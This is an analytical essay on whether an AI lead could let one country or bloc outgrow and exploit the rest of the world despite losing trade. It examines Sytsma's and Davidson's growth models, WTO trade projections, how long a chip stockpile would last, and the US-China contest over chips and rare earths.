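The model compares a leading country or bloc with a follower. It tracks gaps in technology (x), the use of AI in the economy (z), computer hardware (h) and other capital (k). Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means that they are equal. The income gap is

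y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z).

If the leader had twice the follower's level of technology and, through its use of AI, twice the follower's effective labour, its income would at first be about 2.6 times the follower's. That would rise to four times once the leader's capital had caught up with its productivity.

When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, the gaps in technology and use change at the rates

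dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z.

If λx is negative, the technology gap tends to close as the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, it would halve in about five years without other influences. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI further and the gap tends to widen, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. λz describes the gap in use in the same way, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. β measures how much the leader learns by using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use.

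A lead can also grow when both gaps would close on their own. This happens when

βρ > λx·λz.

If λx and λz are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.3, a fixed gap of 1 in the use of AI would support a technology gap of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. That technology gap would in turn support a gap in use of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Each round of this feedback more than doubles the gap in use, so the lead widens. If β and ρ were only 0.1, a gap in use of 1 would support a gap of 0.25 after one round, and the lead would fade.

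A shortage of hardware weakens this loop, because software that a country has no computers to run teaches its developers nothing. But it can create another loop. The leader spends part of its higher income on computers, uses them to run more AI, learns from doing so and becomes richer still. With μ for the rate at which an income gap becomes a hardware gap, and λh for the rate at which the hardware gap would change on its own, the lead widens if

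βμ > λx(λh + μ).

This condition applies when λx is negative and other capital adjusts quickly. For example, with λx and λh at −0.2 and β at 0.3, the lead widens if μ is 0.1 and fades if μ is 0.05. Sytsma links a μ of 0.1 to spending about 10 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, which he likens to wartime mobilisation.

### What the simulations can and cannot tell us

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. Feedback was weak enough for the gap to close in 20 to 24 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted. Between 39 and 62 percent produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the remaining runs, the gap widened slowly, leaving the leader about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years.

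These percentages would have been different if Sytsma had chosen other ranges for his parameters, even with no change in the world, so they are not probabilities. He drew each parameter at random from a wide range and treated every value as equally likely. For β and ρ, he used the range from 0 to 1 because no historical evidence exists for either.

The range for λx matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5 percent of the draws should be positive. Whenever λx is positive, the lead grows, because λz is negative and nothing else in the model can then stabilise the gap. Assuming an intelligence explosion therefore commits most runs to a growing lead before the simulation starts.

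Self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx) also accounts for nearly all the extreme outcomes. It was present in 96 percent of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Roughly four-fifths of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached that gap, compared with 82 of the other 1,500 or so, or about 5 percent. All but two of those 82 did so through reinvestment in hardware.

Sytsma bases the upper limit for λx on the idea that automated research could make software improve four times as fast. He assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after rivals imitate it. He gives some evidence for the half but none for the quarter. If only an eighth remained, the upper limit would be about 0.26 and slightly fewer than half of the draws would be self-reinforcing.

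The model also leaves out trade between the two blocs, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. If the follower could buy the leader's AI services, its income would rise and the gap might narrow. But the follower might also neglect its own AI industry, leaving the leader with more customers and more experience. In the model, the leader can turn income into computers even if it depends on foreign suppliers, so the hardware loop is more doubtful once trade is considered. The hundredfold gap is therefore poor evidence about what would happen after a rupture.

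### How long do leads last?

In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that Britain once dominated machinery and the United States once dominated semiconductors, and that both leads eroded as other countries learned and copied. His parameter ranges give a rough idea of how fast a lead would erode. They draw on how quickly technical knowledge becomes obsolete, how quickly smartphones spread and how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. Without feedback, gaps in AI use and in hardware would halve in about two to eight years, and a technology gap would halve in a little under five years at his central estimate. None of these precedents involves a leader determined to stop others from catching up.

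In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. This suggests that controlling the most advanced chips does not guarantee a long lead in software. But one release in early 2025 is weak evidence of the size of the gap in late 2026, and matching a model is easier than matching the infrastructure needed to run it across an economy.

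According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times China's, though China's government also spends heavily. The Council also reports that Chinese organisations employ about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers, compared with 32 percent for American ones, and that China generates twice as much electricity as the United States. The United States ranked only 24th in a Microsoft study of the share of people using generative AI in late 2025. It is therefore further ahead in developing AI than in using it, and in Sytsma's model a country must use a technology as well as invent it to turn it into income.

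Even a short lag could leave a follower much poorer than the leader if growth were fast enough. Suppose a follower reaches each level of output one year after the leader. If both grow by 5.8 percent a year, the leader stays about 6 percent richer. If both grow by 50 percent a year, it stays 50 percent richer, even though the lag is still one year. A country could therefore have a large economic lead during an explosion in growth even if foreign developers frequently released models nearly as good as its own.

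The follower may also try to slow the leader down. Sytsma simulated a policy that restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and hinders its hardware expansion. The policy begins when the leader is five times as rich as the follower. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. Starting earlier helped, particularly when technology was self-reinforcing. A follower that controls essential supplies therefore has a reason to cut them off before it knows whether the lead will last.

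A lead is worth less if it erodes, but the prospect of losing it can also give the leader a reason to exploit it early. A leader that expects to stay ahead can benefit from being first without threatening anyone, so that benefit adds nothing to G. A leader that expects to lose its lead might deny chips to its rivals to prolong it, and the value of the extra years would count towards G. In the invented example of AI profits, three more years without serious competition would be worth about $3.5 trillion, or a little over 10 percent of one year's GDP. The leader would earn this only if its foreign customers kept buying.

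## Does a rupture cost relatively less as the leader's output grows?

A rupture costs relatively less if the leader's output grows faster than its trade. AI could have that effect, but it could also make trade grow as fast as output or faster, and the relative cost would then stay the same or rise. Rapid growth also helps a country get back to its old level of output sooner. That makes a rupture look less costly, partly because a comparison with old output ignores what the country would have produced without the rupture.

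### If imports stay the same size

Suppose Americans keep buying the same amount of foreign goods while their total spending triples, and then triples again. Imports are 9 percent of spending today, so they would fall to 3 percent and then to 1 percent. With a trade elasticity of 5, the formula for losing all trade gives a loss of 1.9 percent of consumption today, 0.6 percent after the first tripling and 0.2 percent after the second.

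As the leader's output grows, the loss barely changes in dollars, so it falls as a share of income. It is $617 billion a year today, $601 billion in an economy three times as large and $596 billion in one nine times as large. When imports are a small part of spending, the formula's loss is roughly the value of the imports divided by the elasticity, so it stays about the same if imports don't change.

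All of this assumes that imports do not grow with output. But people who become nine times richer usually buy more of most things, and factories that make nine times as much usually need more materials. The assumption might hold if the extra output were mostly software, advice and entertainment that AI could produce with domestic resources, or if foreign suppliers couldn't expand.

A less extreme assumption is based on the common finding that trade between two places rises with the size of both economies. In the simplest version of this rule, a country's import share is proportional to the rest of the world's share of world output. Other countries now produce about 70 percent of world output. If American output grew ninefold and theirs did not change, their share would fall to 21 percent, and imports would fall to 2.6 percent of American spending. The United States would still import more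 than two and a half times as much as it does today.

If other countries grew as fast as the United States, the import share would not fall. The table shows the loss from giving up all trade in each of the three cases.

| Assumption | Today | US output × 3 | US output × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports stay the same size | 1.9% ($0.6 trillion) | 0.6% ($0.6 trillion) | 0.2% ($0.6 trillion) |
| Only the United States grows, and trade follows the size of both economies | 1.9% ($0.6 trillion) | 1.2% ($1.1 trillion) | 0.5% ($1.6 trillion) |
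| All countries grow equally | 1.9% ($0.6 trillion) | 1.9% ($1.8 trillion) | 1.9% ($5.5 trillion) |

So growth from AI makes a rupture cost relatively less only if the leader's imports lag behind its output, either because the leader outgrows its trading partners or for some other reason. The table also keeps the elasticity at 5 throughout, which would be too high if the last 1 percent of imports consisted of things the leader couldn't replace.

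Even if the loss shrinks as a percentage of the leader's output, the leader's decision might not change. Suppose that exploiting its lead would bring in $500 billion a year after every cost except lost trade, and would certainly end all its trade. The leader would hold back today, because it would lose $617 billion. If its economy were nine times as large and its imports stayed the same, both the gain and the loss would be tiny shares of its income, but it would still lose $596 billion to gain $500 billion.

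The decision changes if the gain grows with the economy, for example because a ninefold larger economy makes concessions from other countries more valuable. It could also change if the leader wants something other than money. A richer country can give up the same $596 billion with less hardship, so it may be willing to pay that much for security or dominance even if it was not before. The claim is therefore more plausible for a leader that seeks power than for one that seeks income.

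### How long does it take to regain what was lost?

If a rupture reduces output by a fraction L, and output then grows at a continuous rate g, the time it takes to return to the old level is

−ln(1 − L)/g.

The formula holds because output starts at (1 − L) of its old level and grows by a factor of e^(gt) in t years. A country that loses 10 percent of its output needs about five years to regain it at 2 percent growth, about four months at 30 percent growth, and eight weeks if output doubles every year.

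A rupture looks almost harmless to a fast-growing economy in these numbers because they use the country's own past output as the baseline. The leader's choice should instead be judged against what it would have produced if it had kept trading. A permanent 10 percent loss leaves it 10 percent below that path however fast it grows. If output doubles every year for ten years, the missing tenth is by then about 100 times what the whole economy produced at the start.

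By contrast, a temporary loss becomes a smaller share of total consumption as growth speeds up. Suppose consumption is 10 percent lower in the first year and then returns to the path it would have followed. At 2 percent growth, the country loses 0.9 percent of its total consumption over ten years. If consumption doubles every year, it loses only 0.01 percent, because most of the decade's consumption comes in the last few years. However, this calculation gives a dollar in the tenth year the same weight as a dollar in the first, when the fast-growing country was about 500 times poorer. A government that cared about the proportion people lost each year would see the same loss in both cases, a tenth of one year's consumption.

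Rapid growth can even raise the cost of a rupture that delays growth. If output grows 2 percent a year, a two-month delay leaves a country about 0.3 percent poorer than it would have been without the delay, compared with 11 percent poorer if output doubles every year. These figures come from the same formula, solved for the loss instead of time.

Recovery time could still matter politically. People probably notice a fall in their living standards more than growth that never happened, so a government might survive a rupture more easily if incomes returned to their old level within weeks. That would weaken one restraint on the leader without reducing the economic loss.

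### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that a leader might accept a very large trade loss because fast growth would soon make up for it and leave the leader dominant. He calls the piece speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

Davidson's argument begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can take over both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to create more labour, as in Sytsma's Agent World. Davidson expects growth to become *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate would keep rising, but he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

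If two countries grow at the same constant rate, the richer one stays ahead by the same ratio. Davidson illustrates the alternative with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. In this equation the growth rate is k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The gap between them widens even if neither does anything to the other.

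He also expresses the lead in years. A country that is 50 percent richer than another is about 14 years ahead of it when both grow at 3 percent a year. If both later double their output every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as rich. It then produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output on the measure Davidson uses. If it stopped trading and the rest of the world formed one bloc, the bloc would outgrow it. He concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

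He thinks an AI leader could plausibly reach that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70 percent of the total. The analogy is loose, since Britain took four centuries, started from a tiny share and never came close to half of world output. An alliance could reach the threshold more easily, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, according to Davidson.

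He also considers dependence on foreign suppliers, particularly for semiconductors. He suggests that if the United States had more than half of world output and suddenly stopped trading, output might fall by a factor of three everywhere. The United States would still have more than half of the remaining output, so it would still be on course to outgrow the rest of the world.

A threefold fall is a loss of two-thirds, about ten times the 6.6 percent loss that Bloomberg Economics estimated for the first year of a war over Taiwan. Davidson offers it as an illustration, not a forecast. The more important assumption is that every country's output falls by the same proportion. Suppose the United States starts with 60 percent of world output. If its output falls threefold and the rest of the world's falls by half, each will produce half of what remains, and the United States will have lost its majority.

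Davidson thinks a sudden break is unlikely. A leader that could survive without trade would be in a strong bargaining position, so it might negotiate terms that kept trade going but still let it outgrow its partners. Or it might decouple gradually, so that its output never fell but grew more slowly than it otherwise would. He finds gradual decoupling especially plausible, arguing that if output doubled every year, or even every week, a few weeks of slower growth might seem "a very small price to pay for economic dominance".

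Recovery time depends heavily on how fast output doubles. After a threefold fall, output has to double about 1.6 times to return to its old level, which would take 11 days if it doubled every week but 19 months if it doubled every year. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI, though he later came to think a few months was more plausible than he had first believed. If output doubled every three months, recovery would take nearly five months. Recovery within a few weeks would therefore come only at a much later stage of growth than the one in which a leader would first face the choice.

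A leader that avoids trade to increase its share of the world economy makes the whole economy smaller. Davidson accepts that the leader might end up poorer even in the long run, if continued trade would have let every country reach a higher level of technology. His argument works only if the leader values its share of world output for its own sake or for the power that comes with it.

### Would other countries catch up?

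The objection Davidson takes most seriously is technological diffusion, in which followers copy the leader and tend to narrow the gap in Sytsma's model. Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century by copying. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing power, and that graph alone made similar systems easier to build. Foreign developers can train their models on the output of an AI system they pay to use, and engineers can take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy.

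To stop advanced technology from spreading abroad, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales. Selling such technology to a German firm benefits both companies, but it also teaches other people in Germany how the technology works. Neither company counts that as a cost, so the government would have to block the sale or charge for the leaked knowledge. Blocking such sales would lower American GDP in order to raise the American share of future world GDP.

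Davidson doubts the United States would manage this. American firms compete with one another for foreign customers, and many Americans would dislike a policy that made them poorer and shut out other democracies. He can imagine two exceptions. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or the United States and its allies might extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. He says he is more uncertain about diffusion than about any other part of the argument.

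An alliance could itself split. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or a binding agreement could hold the bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop its regions from breaking away. But the allies would need some way to make their agreement binding, and he suggests only in general terms that AI might help.

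In the comments on Forethought's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Davidson had overestimated diffusion. He had made a related case about gradual AI progress in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later wrote that one of the 2019 post's key arguments had an important flaw, and offered an improved version.

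He objected in the comments that spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed, so they would not become 100 times faster just because the leader's economy did. A product would be obsolete by the time foreign engineers had copied it. Spies would also have fewer people to recruit once AI systems did the secret work. Davidson answered that copying should speed up as much as inventing, because copiers can use AI too and start with more clues.

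Kokotajlo was imagining followers with no comparable AI, while Davidson was imagining Europeans who could use American systems or Chinese ones that were six months behind. Davidson then conceded that followers might well be unable to copy the leader's products in time. He estimated that during a very rapid improvement in software, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also thought four times faster and were much smarter.

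But Davidson expected software progress to slow down eventually, after which the followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories took many more years, the followers could still catch up. His disagreement with Kokotajlo was therefore largely about how fast physical industry could grow. Davidson agreed that a leader could outgrow the world if it acquired more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of the slowdown, but he was less confident than Kokotajlo that industry could expand so quickly.

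History partly supports both of them. According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, income per person in Britain was about five times as high as in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. New technology can evidently take centuries to spread. But Japan's rise shows that a well-organised country can copy it much faster, and the countries most likely to challenge an AI leader resemble Japan more than Mali.

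They also disagreed about who would collect the gains from trade. Davidson's example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. ASML could wait six months and sell to the leader's rival, so it might demand a large part of the profits. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy the company, bribe its staff or go to its suppliers. Davidson replied that going to the suppliers would take many months, because ASML had built up its factories over many years. He thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage other countries' AI projects for years, leaving ASML with no rival buyer to wait for. A leader that did this would already be exploiting its lead.

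Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, questioned whether outgrowing the rest of the world would let a state dominate it. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can dominate neither, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, though he thought a large enough technological lead might eventually overcome nuclear deterrence. If Winter-Levy is right, outgrowing the world is worth less than it seems, and a leader should be willing to give up less trade for it.

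### What if AI increases trade?

Economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) expect AI to make trade larger relative to output. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* projects that by 2040 AI will raise world trade by 34 to 37 percent and world GDP by 12 to 13 percent, compared with a baseline without it. The ranges come from four scenarios, which differ mainly in how far poorer countries catch up in technology and digital infrastructure.

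About half of the extra trade comes from lower trade costs. AI can reduce these costs by translating, checking contracts, planning shipments and helping firms comply with customs rules. eBay provides some evidence of this. When it introduced machine translation, American exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5 percent in quantity and 13.1 percent in revenue.

The other half would come from a few regions producing most AI services and selling them to everyone else, and from AI raising productivity most in industries that trade a lot. Trade in services that firms can deliver online would grow by up to 42 percent.

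In these projections, trade grows about 20 percent more than GDP. If the American import share followed the world average, it would rise from 9 percent to about 10.8 percent, and the loss from giving up all trade would rise from 1.9 to 2.3 percent of consumption. The increase is small, but in the example with fixed imports the relative loss falls.

The projections are less informative about an AI explosion. The WTO takes its productivity gains from Aghion and Bunel's fairly modest estimate, and none of its scenarios includes anything like a single country growing ninefold. In a summary, *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, four WTO economists (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025) also describe the results as optimistic, partly because the projections assume a larger fall in trade costs than earlier work did. Trade costs could hardly fall that far while the leader was threatening other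 governments.

The extra trade is also uneven. Trade in primary inputs, which include raw materials, grows by up to 10 percent, less than GDP does. Production of electronic equipment grows by up to 40 percent because AI services need chips. A leader might therefore depend relatively less on imported raw materials in general but need far more foreign electronics.

Davidson argues that trade might matter even more after a large breakthrough. AI would supply abundant mental labour, which is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. He imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build robots with the machines they already have. He expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place in other countries, even if the United States has a big lead. A ban on selling AI abroad would cost American companies a great deal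 of revenue and might hand their customers to Chinese competitors.

The potential loss could then grow with the power of the AI. In the invented example of AI profits, American firms kept a fifth of a 10 percent increase in foreign output, and their share came to about 5 percent of American GDP. If much better AI doubled output both in the United States and abroad, and American firms still kept a fifth of the foreign increase, they would earn about $15 trillion, or 23 percent of the doubled American GDP. If strong competition reduced their share to a twentieth, they would earn about 6 percent of that GDP.

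Profits on that scale would probably also raise imports, since the main reason to earn money abroad is to spend it there. The leader could buy foreign companies and land instead of goods, but a rupture would put those assets at risk too.

Even Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the leader grows fastest, starts with trade. In the exchange under Forethought's post, he describes an AI company that sells software and other products to pay for the raw materials and labour it needs to build an economy run by robots. Money becomes almost worthless to the company only after it has built enough of that economy to outgrow everyone else. He assumes that no one attacks the leader or imposes a very strong embargo on it, though he thinks an embargo might fail. On this account, the leader would lose most from a rupture while its lead was new, when its rivals would also have the best chance of stopping it.

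## Would a rupture also damage the AI lead?

A rupture could damage the lead if the leader's AI depends on foreign inputs that are hard to replace. The leader would then destroy part of what it was trying to gain, and T, the expected trade loss, would grow along with G, the marginal gain from exploitation. This is the most serious cost-side objection to the claim, because the claim depends on G growing faster than T as AI improves.

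Davidson notes in his Forethought post that growth models usually treat output as a single quantity, but a real economy needs roads, robots, solar panels and chip-making machines, and no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson guesses that a sudden break would cut output threefold, but we can't tell from that figure whether the loss would grow or shrink as AI improved.

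### When home capacity outgrows an imported input

Suppose a country's output is

**Y = 1/(0.91/A + 0.09/M).**

Y is a weighted harmonic mean of home capacity (A) and the supply of imported inputs (M), so the two inputs are weak links, like the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model. Home capacity is everything that domestic workers, machines and AI systems can do. The weights reflect the 9 percent of American spending that goes to foreign goods.

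At first A, imports (M) and output (Y) all equal 1. If a rupture halves M, output falls to 0.92, a loss of 8 percent. If AI raises A to 10 while M stays at 1, output rises to 5.5. A rupture that then halves M cuts output to 3.7, a loss of 33 percent. The country loses the same quantity of imports in both cases, but the second loss of output is 22 times as large as the first, although the economy is only 5.5 times as large.

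This can reverse the leader's decision. Suppose that exploiting its lead would gain it 20 percent of its output, after every cost except lost trade, and would certainly halve its imported inputs. When A is 1, the leader goes ahead because losing that trade reduces its output by only 8 percent. When A is 10, the gain is still 20 percent of output, and 5.5 times as large in absolute terms, but the leader holds back because losing the trade would reduce its output by 33 percent. In this example, growth from AI makes trade matter more, contrary to the claim.

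The result depends on how easily home capacity can replace imports. If the two were perfect substitutes, output would be 0.91A + 0.09M, and halving M would reduce output by 4.5 percent when A is 1 but by only half a percent when A is 10. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. It is 0.5 in the first example and infinite for perfect substitutes. When it is exactly 1, output is A^0.91 · M^0.09, and halving M reduces output by 6 percent at any level of A.

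| Elasticity of substitution | Loss from halving M, A = 1 | A = 10 | A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 8% | 33% | 48% |
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the elasticity is above 1, losing imports therefore matters less and less to a leader that outgrows them. This was the case in the earlier example with fixed imports, which assumed fairly easy replacement. If the elasticity is below 1, the same growth makes the leader more vulnerable.

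The large losses also require imports to lag behind home capacity. If M rose to 10 along with A, halving M would reduce output by 8 percent, as it does today. The first formula also exaggerates the effect of stopping imports completely, because it has output falling to zero, whereas a real country would find some poor substitute first.

### How to tell which case holds

If the leader spends a rising share of its output on the scarce input as its own capacity grows, that would suggest it is becoming more dependent on that input, even if the quantity it buys hasn't changed. If foreign suppliers are paid what their goods add to output, imports start at 9 percent of the value of output in every case. When A reaches 10 and M stays at 1, the import share rises to 50 percent in the hard-to-replace case and falls to 1 percent with perfect substitutes.

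Spending on AI chips has risen. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them and relies on foreign factories to make them, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, 103 percent more than a year earlier. This fits the hard-to-replace case but doesn't prove it, because firms might also spend more on chips if each unit of computing power has become cheaper and they buy far more of it. Economists would need separate figures for prices and quantities to tell which explanation is right.

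A sudden cut in supply would be a better test. If factories that lose half of an input keep producing nearly as much as similar factories that lose none, they have evidently found a substitute. The test should cover several years, because the answer probably changes over time. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), a University of Cambridge essay, notes that about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured items consists of components, many so specialised that only a few firms make them. But it argues that all but a few parts of the AI supply chain have an alternative if governments plan ahead. The elasticity may therefore be well below 1 in the first year and above 1 some years later.

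AI could shorten that period. A leader's systems might design motors that work without rare earths, or help engineers get a new chip factory running sooner. A powerful lead would then increase the leader's output and make its imports easier to replace. The objection is strongest if the leader gains a huge advantage in software before it can build physical things much faster.

### How long could existing chips sustain a lead?

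A factory uses up gallium as it produces, so it has to stop when its stockpile runs out, but chips last for years. If a rupture stopped all deliveries tomorrow, the leader's AI systems would still run, and at first it would lose only growth in computing power.

The lead would therefore erode gradually. Suppose the leader has q times as much computing power as its closest rival. After the rupture its stock shrinks at a continuous rate δ as chips fail, while the rival's stock grows at a rate g. The rival draws level after

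**ln(q)/(g + δ)**

years. If the leader starts with five times the rival's computing power, loses a tenth of its chips each year, and faces a rival whose stock doubles annually, its lead in computing power lasts two years. If it starts with only twice as much, the lead lasts about ten months.

These figures are invented, but in them the rival's growth matters more than the lifetime of the chips. If no chips failed, the fivefold lead would last 2.3 years. If 30 percent failed each year, it would still last 1.5 years. The more important uncertainty is whether the rival would keep receiving chips. In a war over Taiwan, both sides might lose their main source of chips, and the leader could stay well ahead even though both would progress more slowly than they would have without the war. If foreign suppliers cut off only the leader, the rival could catch up at full speed.

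Better software would also let the leader get more out of its existing chips. If the computing power needed to run the leader's programs halved every year, and the rival's programs didn't improve, the fivefold lead would last about 15 years. This is an extreme case, because a rival would probably copy some of the improvements. But the optimistic estimates of automated AI research imply a tenfold acceleration within about a year and a half, which is shorter than the two-year window. It is doubtful that this acceleration could happen without new chips.

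The leader would have little idle computing capacity. In November 2025 an Nvidia executive told investors that cloud companies had sold out of computing power and that every installed generation of chips was fully in use, according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*. That included Ampere, which dates from 2020, so chips can evidently remain useful for at least five years. This helps a leader that can't buy new ones, but a government that wanted many chips for a cyber campaign would have to take them from businesses or researchers.

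The leader would also soon fall behind its own previous path. If its stock of chips had been doubling every year and a tenth of them failed annually, it would have a third less computing power after six months than without the rupture, and 55 percent less after a year. Officials might not notice at first, because their existing systems would work as well as before.

A two-year lead may be too short for some of the leader's aims. An AI-assisted attack on computer networks might take effect in days, but if Washington demanded limits on China's armed forces, it would need China to keep to them for many years. Chinese leaders who expected the American lead to disappear in two years could agree, delay and later rearm. A temporary lead is therefore most useful for gains that are hard to reverse, such as destroying a rival's data centres or taking control of its chip supply, but these actions are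 also the most likely to start a war.

The threat of a rupture should restrain the leader beforehand. But once chips stop arriving, the leader could feel pressure to act soon, because its stock of chips will shrink and waiting only weakens its position. A declining state in Powell's model may prefer to fight now for a similar reason.

### Small imports at central points

An import can have this much influence even if very little money is spent on it. Political scientists explain this by who controls the central points in a network, rather than by how much two countries trade. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it.

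*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than other points. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut adversaries off from it (the chokepoint effect) or collect information on what passes through it (the panopticon effect). In 2018, for example, the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign firms even if they had no presence in America. The threat to those firms was serious largely because of the American position in global finance.

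A state needs more than control of a hub to use it against others. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies could use financial messaging both to watch adversaries and to exclude them, as long as they agreed with one another. With the internet, the US government could make companies hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries out.

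Their argument challenges the more optimistic view of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two leading theorists of interdependence, who held that networks have several possible hubs and that dependence tends to be mutual and to become less lopsided over time. Nye later applied this view to cybersecurity, arguing that states with entangled economies are less likely to launch attacks that would also hurt themselves.

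An AI lead could strengthen the leader's position by making its AI services another hub that other countries depend on. But a rival might control a different hub. The two would then depend on each other, though each side's power would come from a few products and have little to do with the total value of trade. The United States and China are roughly in this position today.

### The contest over chips and rare earths

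The nearest real test began when the Biden administration widened its controls on exports of chip technology to China in December 2024. China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, all of which are used in semiconductors or defence systems. China added controls on seven rare-earth elements in April 2025, after President Trump announced global tariffs, and broadened its restrictions in October, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

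American buyers would struggle to find some of these materials elsewhere. China produced nearly all the world's gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

In late October 2025, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. Both sides eased tariffs, and China suspended the mineral ban and its newer rare-earth controls for a year. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese controls had helped pressure Washington into backing down in the trade war. China retained its leverage by keeping its general licensing requirements and its ban on sales to the American military. The United States kept its ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips.

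Neither country seems to have suffered much from refusing to sell. Nvidia's sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, were only about $50 million in the quarter ending in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. American controls and competition from Chinese chipmakers both contributed to the shortfall. Yet Nvidia's total revenue doubled over the following year. The company expects revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter, assuming no data-centre computing sales to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Losing one market costs Nvidia relatively little when customers elsewhere want more chips than it can supply.

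China also found other customers. It exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), an article on a German investor website. Only 9.6 percent, or about 4,000 tonnes, went to the United States, the lowest share in the series.

Buyers on both sides had more to lose than sellers. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips for training their models, though some rented them in other countries. In the United States, a shortage of magnets can stop a factory that makes motors worth many times as much as the magnets inside them. *US-China-Handelsfrieden* notes that supply shortages had already delayed production in 2025. A careful count of the output lost to those delays would be the best available evidence of how easily manufacturers can replace these materials.

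The low American share of magnet exports could mean that American manufacturers have found other suppliers, which would make them less vulnerable, or that China is still holding back supplies. American trade officials continue to demand concrete action on rare earths, which points towards the second explanation. Washington is also preparing to buy less from China. From January 2027, American defence contractors will be barred from using magnets made in China or from materials refined there.

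The truce held through most of 2026, although not all the tariff changes were negotiated. In February the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency law. In September the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended the truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by two months, as The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reported.

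On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, issuing a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), chip exporters need a licence if a data centre will give companies from China or 21 other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Data centres must also identify their customers and the customers' owners. The rule uses American control over chips both to exclude rivals and to watch them, the two strategies that Farrell and Newman describe.

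Fear of China's response may have slowed earlier enforcement. The American government was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on exports to the company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A president's offhand explanation of a dispute between two of his departments isn't strong evidence. But if he was right, the need for a few essential imports affected a decision about the American AI lead.

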